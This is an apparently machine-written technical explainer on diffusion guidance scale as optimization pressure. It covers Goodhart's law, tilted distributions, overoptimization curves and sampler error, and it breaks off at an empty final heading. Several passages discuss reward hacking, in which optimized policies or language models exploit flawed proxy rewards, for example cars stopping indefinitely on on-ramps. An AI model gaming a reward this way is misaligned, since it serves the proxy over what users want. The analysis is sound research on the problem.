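# Guidance scale as a measure of optimization pressure, and what goes wrong when it is set high

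## What is a guidance scale, and what is overoptimization?

A guidance scale is a number that sets how strongly a guidance term steers a generative model toward a goal during sampling. The goal may be a class of image, such as malamutes, a text description, or a high reward for a robot's plan. Raising the scale a little usually gives more of what the user asked for, but raising it a lot tends to spoil the output, with colours that saturate, pictures that come out alike, or plans that are impossible to carry out. Overoptimization is a specific failure in which the quantity that guidance increases keeps rising while what the user actually wanted gets worse.

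### From noise to a sample

Guidance is easiest to follow in a diffusion model, which makes a sample by removing noise. Training adds random noise to a photograph in small steps until only noise remains. A network receives a noisy picture and its step number, and learns to predict the noise in the picture. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes the training loss as the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise.

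That prediction, multiplied by a negative factor that depends only on the noise level, also estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. The score points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture raises its probability density fastest.

Sampling runs the corruption backwards. It starts from pure noise and repeats one step, given here in the notation of Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, but with the score in place of the predicted noise:

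$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\big(x_t + \beta_t\, s(x_t,t)\big) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $s$ is the learned score, $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added in step $t$ of the corruption, and $z$ is fresh random noise of size $\sigma_t$. Each step moves the picture a short way along the score, rescales it, and adds a little noise. The model that does this without guidance is the base model. Guidance changes only $s$ in this procedure.

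### Two ways to add a goal

In classifier guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol train a separate classifier on noisy images and add its gradient to the score:

$$s_w(x) = s(x) + w\,\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the goal and $w$ is the guidance scale. Bayes' rule explains the form. The log-density of images given the goal, $\log p(x \mid c)$, equals $\log p(x) + \log p(c \mid x)$ minus a term that does not depend on the image, so at $w = 1$ the sum is exactly the score of the conditional distribution. Above 1, the classifier counts for more than Bayes' rule would give it, and the sampler aims at a tilted distribution in which images with a high classifier probability weigh more heavily still. In Dhariwal and Nichol's algorithm the gradient shifts the average outcome of each denoising step, by an amount proportional to that step's noise variance. Their derivation assumes that the classifier's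 log-probability is nearly linear over the distance of one step, which is reasonable when the steps are small.

The classifier has to work on noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one will not do. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of it. They train a single network, and for a random share of the training examples they replace the class label with a blank (10 or 20 percent worked about equally well, 50 percent worse). The same network can then predict noise with the label or without it. At each sampling step it runs twice, and the sampler uses

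$$\hat\epsilon_w = \hat\epsilon(x) + w\,\big(\hat\epsilon(x,c) - \hat\epsilon(x)\big)$$

Suppose that for one pixel the network predicts 0.20 without the label and 0.25 with it. A guidance scale of 1 returns 0.25, while a scale of 8 returns 0.60, which is higher than either prediction.

This formula implies a classifier, though nobody trained one. If both predictions were exact, their difference would be, up to the usual negative constant, the gradient of $\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x)$, which by Bayes' rule equals $\log p(c \mid x)$ minus a constant. Guidance therefore favours pictures that are much more probable given the label than they are in general, which is not quite the same as favouring pictures that are typical of the label. Ho and Salimans note that the two predictions come from an unconstrained neural network, so their difference need not be the gradient of any function. The implied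 classifier is thus only a rough description of the sampler that people actually run.

### Where the scale starts

Both formulas above give the base model at $w = 0$ and ordinary conditional sampling at $w = 1$, and larger values extrapolate beyond the conditional prediction. Maleki and Pourmoazemi and the textbook treatment in *Generative Models* (2026) use this convention. Ho and Salimans instead write the mixture as $(1+w)$ times the conditional prediction minus $w$ times the unconditional one, so $w = 0$ already gives conditional sampling. *DiffuVST* (2023) still uses their formula.

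The effect of a classifier guidance scale depends on whether the model already receives the class label. Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by adding the classifier's gradient to a model that does. In theory, a scale of 1 on such a model is equivalent to a scale of 2 on an unconditional one.

| Source and set-up | Value that gives ordinary conditional sampling | Conversion to $w$ |
|---|---|---|
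| Maleki and Pourmoazemi; *Generative Models* | 1 | none |
| Ho and Salimans; *DiffuVST* | 0 | add 1 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, unconditional model | 1 | none |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, class-conditional model | 0 | add 1 (in theory) |

Papers define the guidance scale with different formulas, so comparing two published values requires checking the formula behind each. For example, Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in samples with a guidance strength of 3.0, which is $w = 4$ in the notation used here.

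### Rewards, values and return targets

Any function with a gradient can replace the classifier as the guiding model, such as a reward model that predicts how people would rate a picture, or a value function that estimates the total future reward following an action. *ReGuide* (2026) cites several methods that use value functions in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In these methods, the diffusion model is the policy, its samples are actions, and the value function's gradient steers sampling toward high-value actions.

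Bayes' rule gives $w = 1$ a fixed meaning when the scale multiplies a log-probability. When it multiplies a reward, however, its units are arbitrary, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing $w$ by ten changes nothing. A scale of 5 on a class label therefore can't be compared with a scale of 5 on a reward.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, applied classifier-free guidance to actions. An action's advantage is how much more reward it is expected to bring than the reference policy's average in the same situation. Their guided policy is the reference policy times an increasing function of the advantage, with that function raised to the power $w$. They prove that every policy of this form is at least as good as the reference, provided the advantages are correct and the sampling is exact. In their experiments,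 performance improved with the scale only "up to a divergence point".

A return target is a different control from the guidance scale $w$. A return is the total reward that a trajectory collects, and some policies and planners are conditioned on it. In training, each recorded trajectory is labelled with the return it achieved. When the model is used, the operator enters the return to aim for. Raising the target from 50 to 100 changes the condition but not its weight, $w$. A planner can have both controls, and either can cause trouble on its own. A target higher than any return in the data gives the network a condition that was absent from training, even at $w = 1$, and a large $w$ can produce strange samples even under a condition that was in the training data.

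### Goodhart's law

The proxy objective is the quantity that guidance increases, and the true objective is what the user wants. The worry about high scales is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

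Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the law covers several mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. Of a thousand generated malamutes, one gets the highest classifier score partly because it is a good malamute and partly because the classifier happens to overrate it. In the extremal variant, optimization moves outcomes into a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A reward model that learned from ordinary photographs that people like vivid colour may keep rewarding vividness in colours that no photograph contains. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals, such as a contributor of training images who knows which scoring model will guide the generator and adds a watermark that the model overrates. In the causal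 variant, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, such as by pasting the word "malamute" into the picture.

The extremal variant is probably the most worrying when raising a guidance scale. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens it to extrapolation and the regressional variant to interpolation, and says that extremal failures can involve a sharp change in behaviour with little or no warning. Good results at moderate scales are then weak evidence that high scales will also work well.

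The word "adversarial" causes confusion here because it has another meaning in machine learning. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier err, and Ho and Salimans point out that classifier guidance resembles the procedure for making one because both follow a classifier's gradient. But guidance involves no second party with rival goals, and under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions the resulting failure looks closer to extremal. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that it is based on agents, whereas the regressional and extremal variants are based on statistics. The post also questions whether Goodhart's original law was about the regressional variant.

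That last doubt is partly justified, because regression alone need not make anything worse. Suppose the proxy equals the true objective plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with equal variance. A sample with a proxy value of 4 then has an expected true value of 2, and one with a proxy value of 6 has an expected true value of 3. The proxy overstates the true value by a growing amount, but further optimization still increases the expected true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful, and long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to hold. According to the summary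 of these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, and outcomes get progressively worse as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

### The curve

Overoptimization produces a characteristic pattern when the proxy and the true objective are plotted against the guidance scale. The proxy rises across the whole range. The true objective, estimated by a measure independent of the guiding model, rises at first, then flattens, peaks and falls. Overoptimization begins at that peak, which can't be located from the proxy's curve alone.

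Ho and Salimans's measurements on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, have roughly this shape. Inception Score rewards pictures that an image classifier can label with confidence, so it can stand in for the proxy. FID measures the distance between generated and real pictures as populations, and lower is better. For their 128-by-128-pixel model with 256 sampling steps:

| $w$ | Inception Score | FID |
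|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 82 | 7.27 |
| 1.3 | 158 | 2.43 |
| 2.0 | 298 | 7.86 |
| 5.0 | 421 | 21.53 |

FID is best at a scale barely above ordinary conditional sampling, while Inception Score is still rising at the top of the range. FID is a poor measure of what a user wants from a single picture, because it penalizes lost variety as well as lost realism. Someone who needs one convincing malamute may not mind that the other samples resemble it. Both scores also depend on an Inception image classifier, so neither is a fully independent measure of image quality.

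### Three sources of damage

We can't tell from a falling curve alone why it falls, and the possible causes need different fixes. One possible cause is proxy error, which is damage that would appear even in exact samples from the tilted distribution, because the proxy differs from the true objective. For example, if a reward model rates garish pictures above natural ones, even a perfect sampler will produce garish pictures.

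Sampling error is damage that occurs because the sampler does not produce its target distribution. Frans and colleagues found a case where such a mismatch helped. In one version of their method, the function of the advantage is 1 for actions at least as good as average and 0 for the rest. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power changes nothing, so in theory every positive scale $w$ should give the same policy. Yet they found that varying the scale could still improve performance, so something in the learned network or the sampling procedure responds to $w$ in a way that the ideal distribution does not. The standard remedies for strong guidance also act on sampling. Maleki and Pourmoazemi recommend clipping, rescaling or rescheduling the guidance to address washed-out textures, drifting brightness and one attribute disrupting another, without changing the training objective.

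Extrapolation error arises when a learned network is given inputs or conditions unlike its training data. It can occur in the denoising network, as when someone sets a return target that no recorded trajectory reached, or in the guiding model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the second case in language models, where strong optimization pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, and superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score. This failure of the guiding model also produces proxy error, which a better sampler cannot fix because exact sampling would only produce more of the outputs the model overrates. Training the guiding model on wider data might fix it.

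## What should happen, in theory, as the scale rises?

We assume for now that the sampler is perfect, so its outputs follow exactly the distribution that the guidance scale specifies, with no sampling error. We can then use a little calculus to find how the proxy and the true objective change as $w$ rises.

### The tilted distribution

Let $p(x)$ be the base distribution and $r(x)$ the proxy objective, which may be a classifier's log-probability or a reward. The tilted distribution at scale $w$ is

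$$p_w(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{w r(x)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{w r(x)}\big]$$

where $Z(w)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one sample's proxy value is a unit higher than another's, tilting multiplies its relative weight by $e^w$, which is 2.7 at $w = 1$ and about 3,000 at $w = 8$.

As a simple example, suppose the base model produces a single number $x$ from the normal distribution $N(0,1)$. The proxy is $r = x$ and the true objective is $u = x - x^2/8$. We can think of $x$ as the vividness of a picture's colours. The reward model's score always rises with vividness, but the user prefers more only up to $x = 4$. Multiplying the base density, proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$, by $e^{wx}$ and completing the square gives a density proportional to $e^{-(x-w)^2/2}$. The tilted distribution is therefore $N(w,1)$, so guidance moves the mean from 0 to $w$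 and leaves the variance at 1.

The tilted distribution also solves an optimization problem. Among all distributions $q$, it is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \frac{1}{w}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, measures how far $q$ has moved from the base model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. The definition of $p_w$ implies that $r = \frac{1}{w}\log(p_w Z/p)$, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

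$$\frac{1}{w}\log Z(w) - \frac{1}{w}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_w)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p_w$, so $p_w$ is the unique maximizer. In the example, a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance 1 has an expected proxy of $m$ and a KL divergence of $m^2/2$ nats from the base. The difference $m - m^2/(2w)$ is largest at $m = w$, which is the mean of $p_w$.

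The guidance scale thus sets how heavily the proxy is weighted against distance from the base model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model, usually maximizes the same quantity but puts its coefficient $\beta$ on the KL term, so that $\beta = 1/w$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for whole trajectories of an agent, so $x$ can be a plan as well as a picture. Theorems about exact optima in the RLHF literature therefore apply to guidance too, to the extent that samplers reach the tilted distribution. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that common approximations do not reach it.

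### Scales above 1

When $r(x)$ is a correct log-likelihood, $\log p(c \mid x)$, a scale of 1 gives exact conditioning by Bayes' rule, so pictures with the label $c$ appear in the proportions in which they really occur. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) extends this reading to rewards, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r}$ as the likelihood. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) makes this reading literal by shifting the reward so that its highest value is 0, which puts $e^{r}$ between 0 and 1 and lets it be the probability of some event. However, nobody observes this event, and a reward with no upper limit, such as $r = x$, can't be read this way.

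Setting $w = 2$ squares the likelihood. That would be correct if two independent labellers had both called the picture a malamute, and any whole number $w$ similarly corresponds to $w$ independent labellers who all agree. With only one label, a scale of 8 counts the same evidence eight times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong KL penalty (low $w$) as producing a modest update of the base model, and a weak one as treating the evidence as close to certain.

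Suppose the base model produces two kinds of picture equally often, and labellers would call the first kind a malamute with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. At $w = 1$ the first kind makes up 60 percent of samples, and at $w = 8$ it makes up 96 percent. Raising the scale magnifies a classifier's errors in the same way. If the classifier overstates the label's probability for a picture by a factor of 1.2, that picture gets 1.2 times its proper weight at $w = 1$ and 4.3 times at $w = 8$.

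In classifier-free guidance, the implied log-likelihood is $\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x)$ plus a constant, so the tilted distribution is proportional to $p(x \mid c)^w / p(x)^{w-1}$. At $w = 4$, a picture's weight is the fourth power of its probability given the label, divided by the cube of its overall probability.

### How the two objectives change

The log of the tilted density is $\log p(x) + w\,r(x) - \log Z(w)$. Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $r(x) - \mathbb{E}_w[r]$, where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average under the tilted distribution. As $w$ rises, then, samples with an above-average proxy value gain probability and the others lose it. For any true objective $u$ it follows that

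$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[u] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[u\,(r - \mathbb{E}_w[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_w(u, r)$$

and, putting $r$ in place of $u$,

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[r] = \mathrm{Var}_w(r)$$

The expected proxy never falls as the scale rises, because its rate of change is a variance, which can't be negative. If careful measurements show it falling, the sampler is not producing the tilted distribution. The expected true objective can fall, because its rate of change is its covariance with the proxy. It starts to fall where that covariance becomes negative.

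*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to tune soft best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ outputs from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{wr}$. The paper's algorithm searches for the $w$ at which the covariance between proxy and true reward is zero.

In the Gaussian example the expected true objective is $w - (1+w^2)/8$ and the covariance is $1 - w/4$.

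| $w$ | Expected proxy | Expected true objective | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.375 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.875 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.375 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.125 | −1 |

Overoptimization begins at $w = 4$, and at $w = 8$ all the benefit of guidance is gone. Which point marks the start of reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed proxy, depends on the definition. Khalaf and colleagues put the threshold at the peak, $w = 4$. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter test, requiring that optimizing the proxy leave the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. The example meets that test only beyond $w = 8$.

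### Why a good correlation does not prevent the downturn

In ordinary samples from the base model, the correlation between $x$ and $u$ is 0.98, so a developer who checked the proxy on them would find almost nothing wrong with it. The correlation is 0 at $w = 4$ and −0.98 at $w = 8$. Neither function has changed, but the samples now come from a region where $u$ tends to fall as $x$ rises.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives an exact expression for the total change from the base model:

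$$\mathbb{E}_w[u] - \mathbb{E}_0[u] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(u,\, e^{w r}\big)}{Z(w)}$$

The covariance on the right is taken over ordinary samples, but between $u$ and $e^{wr}$ rather than $u$ and $r$. When $w$ is small, $e^{wr}$ is close to $1 + wr$, so the gain is roughly $w\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(u, r)$, an approximation that *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also derives. In the example, this predicts a gain of 0.1 at $w = 0.1$, and the true gain is 0.09875. At $w = 8$, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to samples around $x = 8$, which the base model almost never produces. A positive correlation in ordinary samples therefore guarantees only that some small amount of guidance helps.

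*Correlated Proxies* describes a traffic environment in which the policy that exploited the proxy made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data on human driving could provide little evidence of how well the proxy would score such behaviour.

To create the problem deliberately, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and constructed a proxy that equalled the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. They then used best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As $n$ grew, the true reward rose and then fell. Even when the disagreement affected only the top 5 percent of responses, soft best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $w$ gave about 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about 50.

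*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies the tilted distribution without a guided sampler. It takes 8,192 responses per prompt from a language model, weights each in proportion to $e^{wr}$, and computes the weighted average of a separate "gold" reward that stands in for the true one. This avoids the errors of guided sampling, but a pool of that size can miss a downturn. In the Gaussian example, the true objective falls only beyond $x = 4$, where about one base sample in 32,000 lies. About 77 percent of pools of 8,192 would contain no such sample, and in those pools the weighted average of the true objective would never fall, however high the scale.

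### Loss of variety

Tilting usually narrows the range of outputs, even when the proxy is perfect. Suppose guidance increased the true objective $u$ itself. Because $u = 2 - (x-4)^2/8$ is quadratic, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas for tilting a normal distribution by a quadratic reward give a mean of $4w/(4+w)$ and a variance of $4/(4+w)$. At $w = 8$ the variance is a third of its original value, but there is no overoptimization, since the expected true objective is 1.74 and still rising toward its limit of 2. When guidance uses $r = x$ instead, the variance stays at 1 at every scale, but the true objective eventually collapses.

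A high scale should reduce variety to some extent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL term only counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the KL term prevents total collapse, because a finite tilt leaves some probability on every output that the base model can produce. In practice this guarantee is weak, because the remaining probability can be very small. In the malamute example, the second kind of picture makes up 4 percent of samples at $w = 8$, but only 0.03 percent at $w = 20$.

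A user may also want variety. The covariance identity doesn't cover variety, because it concerns the average of a score that each sample receives separately. Measuring variety requires a metric computed over whole populations of samples, such as FID.

### When no downturn occurs

If the proxy and the true objective differ only by a constant, their covariance equals the variance of the proxy, and the expected true objective rises at every scale. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves that tilting never leaves the user worse off than the base model under the weaker condition that the user's objective never decreases as the proxy rises.

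We can weaken this further. Tilting depends on $x$ only through $r$, so samples with the same proxy value keep the same relative weights. Let $g(r)$ be the average true objective among samples with proxy value $r$. $g$ is the same at every scale, and the expected true objective can fall only if $g$ falls somewhere. Suppose the error $r - u$ is independent of $r$ among samples with high proxy values. Then $g(r)$ is $r$ minus a constant in that region, and once nearly all tilted samples lie there, increasing the scale keeps raising the expected true objective.

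The shape of $g$ also limits how many times the curve can turn. If $g$ has only one peak, the expected true objective can't have more than one either. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point whenever the true reward is bounded and non-negative, but this isn't true in general. With the Gaussian base and proxy from above, a true objective of $1 + \sin x$ has an expected value of $1 + 0.61 \sin w$, which keeps rising and falling as $w$ increases. The error in their proof is that it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the optimization strength.

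There is also no downturn if the error is independent of the true objective. Let the proxy be $r = u + e$, where $u$ is the true objective and the error $e$ is independent of $u$ in the base model. The factor $e^{wr}$ splits into $e^{wu}$ and $e^{we}$, and the second factor has the same average at every value of $u$. Tilting by the proxy therefore changes the distribution of $u$ exactly as tilting by $u$ would. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if, in addition, $u$ has no upper bound and both $u$ and $e$ are light-tailed (very large values become rare at least exponentially fast), the expected true objective grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks.

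If the error is heavy-tailed instead, $Z(w)$ can be infinite at every positive scale, so there is no tilted distribution to sample. Kwa and colleagues show that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying very close to the base model, without improving on its true utility.

Independence is a demanding condition, and Kwa and colleagues warn that it is not enough for the error to average zero at each level of the true objective. Suppose half of the base model's outputs are good, with $u = 1$, and the proxy scores them correctly. The other half are poor, with $u = 0$, and their scores have a normally distributed error of mean 0 and variance 1. The average weight of a good output is $e^w$ and that of a poor one is $e^{w^2/2}$, because the exponential increases the weight of outputs with positive errors far more than it reduces the weight of those with negative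 errors. Good outputs make up 62 percent of samples at $w = 1$, 50 percent at $w = 2$ and 2 percent at $w = 4$. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the general rule, in which an uncertain reward acts like its mean plus a bonus for uncertainty. For a normal error the bonus is $w/2$ times the variance, so it grows with the scale.

To examine the tails of actual reward models, Kwa and colleagues also used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, yet earlier experiments had found overoptimization with learned reward models. To explain this, Kwa and colleagues propose that the errors depend on true quality, because the features that earn an undeserved high score may also be ones that people dislike.

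## Do real samplers produce the distribution the scale asks for?

Real samplers generally don't produce the tilted distribution that the guidance scale specifies. Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance do sample it at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, provided the scores are exact and the steps are small. At higher scales they produce a different distribution, which in the cases researchers have solved is usually narrower than the tilted one and pushed further toward the goal. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) treats this as established. The mismatch matters for Goodhart's law because it can spoil outputs even when the guiding model is perfect.

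### Tilting before and after adding noise

A diffusion sampler passes through many noise levels and uses the score of a noisy distribution at each one. To reach the tilted distribution, it should use the scores we would get by tilting the clean data distribution and then adding noise. Guided samplers add noise first and then tilt, which gives different scores.

*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) gives a short derivation for classifiers, which works for any proxy. Let $x_0$ be a clean picture and $x_t$ a noisy version of it. If we tilt the clean data by $e^{w r(x_0)}$ and then add noise, the density of the noisy picture is proportional to

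$$p_t(x_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{w r(x_0)} \mid x_t\big]$$

where the expectation runs over all the clean pictures that could lie behind $x_t$. The correct guided score is therefore

$$s(x_t,t) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{w r(x_0)} \mid x_t\big]$$

When the proxy is a classifier's log-probability, $e^{w r(x_0)}$ is $p(c \mid x_0)^w$, so the correct term contains the average of $p(c \mid x_0)^w$. A classifier trained on noisy pictures learns the average of $p(c \mid x_0)$, and guidance raises that average to the power $w$. The two are equal at $w = 1$ but generally differ at other values of $w$.

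Suppose one noisy picture has an equal chance of becoming a clear malamute (label probability 0.9) or a clear non-malamute (0.1), and another is certain to become an ambiguous dog (0.5). Both average 0.5, so guidance weights them equally at every scale. At $w = 8$ the correct weights are 0.215 and 0.004, so the first picture should get 55 times the weight of the second. Guidance gives too little weight to noisy pictures that might still become clear examples of the label.

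The mismatch is largest at high noise, when many clean images are still possible, and disappears at the end of sampling, when the noisy image almost determines the clean one.

The correct term is called the Doob h-transform. Computing it requires averaging over all possible final samples at every step, which is infeasible for a large model. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

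### What a cheap estimate does to a simple reward

In practice, reward guidance replaces the average with a few guesses at the final sample, called particles. With one particle, the sampler draws a possible final sample from the current noisy state and follows the gradient of the reward there. Dandapanthula and Boffi solved this case exactly for a normal base distribution and the reward $r(x) = -(x-a)^2$, which is highest at $a$.

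Let $m$ be the expected final value given the current noisy state, and $s^2$ the variance that remains around it. Over many small steps, one-particle guidance averages out to the gradient of $-w(m-a)^2$. The correct guidance is the gradient of

$$-\frac{w\,(m-a)^2}{1 + 2 w s^2}$$

One-particle guidance is thus too strong by a factor of $1 + 2ws^2$. Early in sampling, $s^2$ equals the base variance $v$, so when $wv = 1$ the guidance starts out three times too strong, and it is correct only at the end of sampling.

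Exact tilting shrinks the variance from $v$ to $v/(1+2wv)$, but one-particle guidance shrinks it to $v e^{-2wv}$. One-particle guidance also moves the mean too far. Exact tilting moves it a fraction $2wv/(1+2wv)$ of the way to the reward's peak $a$, so it never reaches $a$, while one-particle guidance overshoots $a$ once $wv$ exceeds about 0.854. The table evaluates the formulas for a base distribution $N(0,1)$ and $a = 3$. A pull of 1 means the mean lands exactly on the peak.

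| $w$ | Pull, exact | Pull, one particle | Variance, exact | Variance, one particle | Expected reward, exact | Expected reward, one particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.667 | 0.607 | −4.67 | −3.59 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.333 | 0.135 | −1.33 | −0.19 |
| 2.25 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 0.182 | 0.011 | −0.48 | −0.74 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.111 | 0.0003 | −0.22 | −0.38 |

As $w$ rises from 1 to 2.25, the expected reward under one-particle guidance falls from −0.19 to −0.74. Under exact tilting, the expected proxy never falls as the scale rises, so the whole drop comes from the sampler, though someone who saw only this curve might suspect a flawed reward.

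Adding particles helps slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the outputs with $k$ particles stay within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\log k}$ of the outputs with one. Going from 8 particles to 64 raises that bound by only 41 percent. The estimate converges to exact guidance as $k$ grows without limit, but using many particles takes a lot of computing time. In their image experiments, generating one picture took 11 to 23 seconds with one particle and 37 to 76 seconds with eight.

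Even the correct gradient gives exact samples only with a noise schedule that makes the final sample independent of the starting noise. That schedule requires unbounded noise at the start, so practitioners use others. These produce too little pull and too much variance, which partly offsets the opposite error from using few particles.

Another shortcut, flow map reward guidance, produces too little variance. It follows the model's deterministic path to its endpoint and evaluates the reward there. At $w = v = 1$ it moves the mean 96 percent of the way to the peak without overshooting, but the variance is only 0.002, compared with 0.333 for the exact tilt.

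### Damping, and the tests on FLUX.1

Since we know the factor by which one-particle guidance is too strong, we can divide by it. Dandapanthula and Boffi's damping schedule replaces the constant scale with

$$w_t = \frac{w}{1+2w s_t^2}, \qquad s_t^2 = \frac{v(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2 + t^2 v}$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished sample). For $w = v = 1$ the scale starts at a third, reaches a half midway and ends at 1. No constant scale has the same effect. The correction is exact for a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, and it costs no extra computation. For a real model nobody knows the right $v$, so it becomes a second number to tune.

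They tried the schedule on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how bright a circular region was compared with the rest of the picture. Undamped guidance brightened the region by removing a welder from the scene, while damped guidance kept the welder. Another reward measured blueness. Undamped guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance kept the fur orange and turned the fox's sweater and the background blue. They also used ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Under undamped guidance, a picture of an archaeologist brushing paper talismans had no visible brush, and a picture of a miner lost its split-scene composition.

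These examples are weak evidence, although they look convincing. The comparison is mainly visual, with four images per condition. Some of the improvement may also come from weaker guidance in the damped runs. At a nominal scale of 100 and the usual damping setting, the formula keeps the scale between 33 and 34 for the first half of the path. For four of the six prompts, the weakest undamped run used a constant 50. The experiments also rescale every reward gradient to a fixed length, which the theory doesn't include.

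We also can't tell sampling error from proxy error by looking at the pictures. The brightness reward doesn't reward the presence of a welder, so an exact sample at a scale of 100 might have no welder either. We can't check this because nobody can draw exact samples from the tilted FLUX.1 distribution.

### Distant modes

Tilting should also shift probability toward the cluster of outputs with the higher reward. Exact guidance does this because its average includes distant outcomes and weights them exponentially by reward. A sampler that estimates this average from a few particles will usually draw them all from the same cluster as the current noisy state, so its estimate misses any better cluster.

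Dandapanthula and Boffi prove an extreme version of this. The base distribution has two equal bumps, at $-\mu$ and $\mu$, and the reward is 0 for positive numbers and $-R$ for negative ones. The exact tilt puts a share $1/(1+e^{-wR})$ of its samples on the positive side. Guidance with any finite number of particles puts only half of its samples there, however large $R$ is. Applying best-of-$n$ to the guided sampler's outputs raises the share to $1 - 2^{-n}$. In 1,000 simulated trials, best-of-4 returned a positive number 93.1 percent of the time, close to the predicted 93.8 percent.

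The theorem depends on a reward that is flat except at the jump, so guidance has no gradient to follow. With a smooth bump centred in the positive half instead, guidance did lean toward the correct side. Best-of-$n$ doesn't reproduce the tilt either, because its success rate depends on $n$, not on the size of the reward difference. With $wR = 1$, the tilted share is 73 percent, which best-of-4 far overshoots.

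They also measured this on FLUX.1, with a vision-language model judging whether a diner's neon sign clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". Its average probability of "yes" over 20 images was 0.78 without guidance and 0.63 with one-particle guidance toward the same judge. It was 0.78 with eight particles and 0.83 with damping. Sampling from the exact tilt could not have lowered the average, because the probability is an increasing function of the reward that guided the sampler. The samples are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but the result suggests that the sampler caused the drop. Keeping the best of 16 images brought all four methods to between 0.90 and 0.91.

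### The same scale with two samplers

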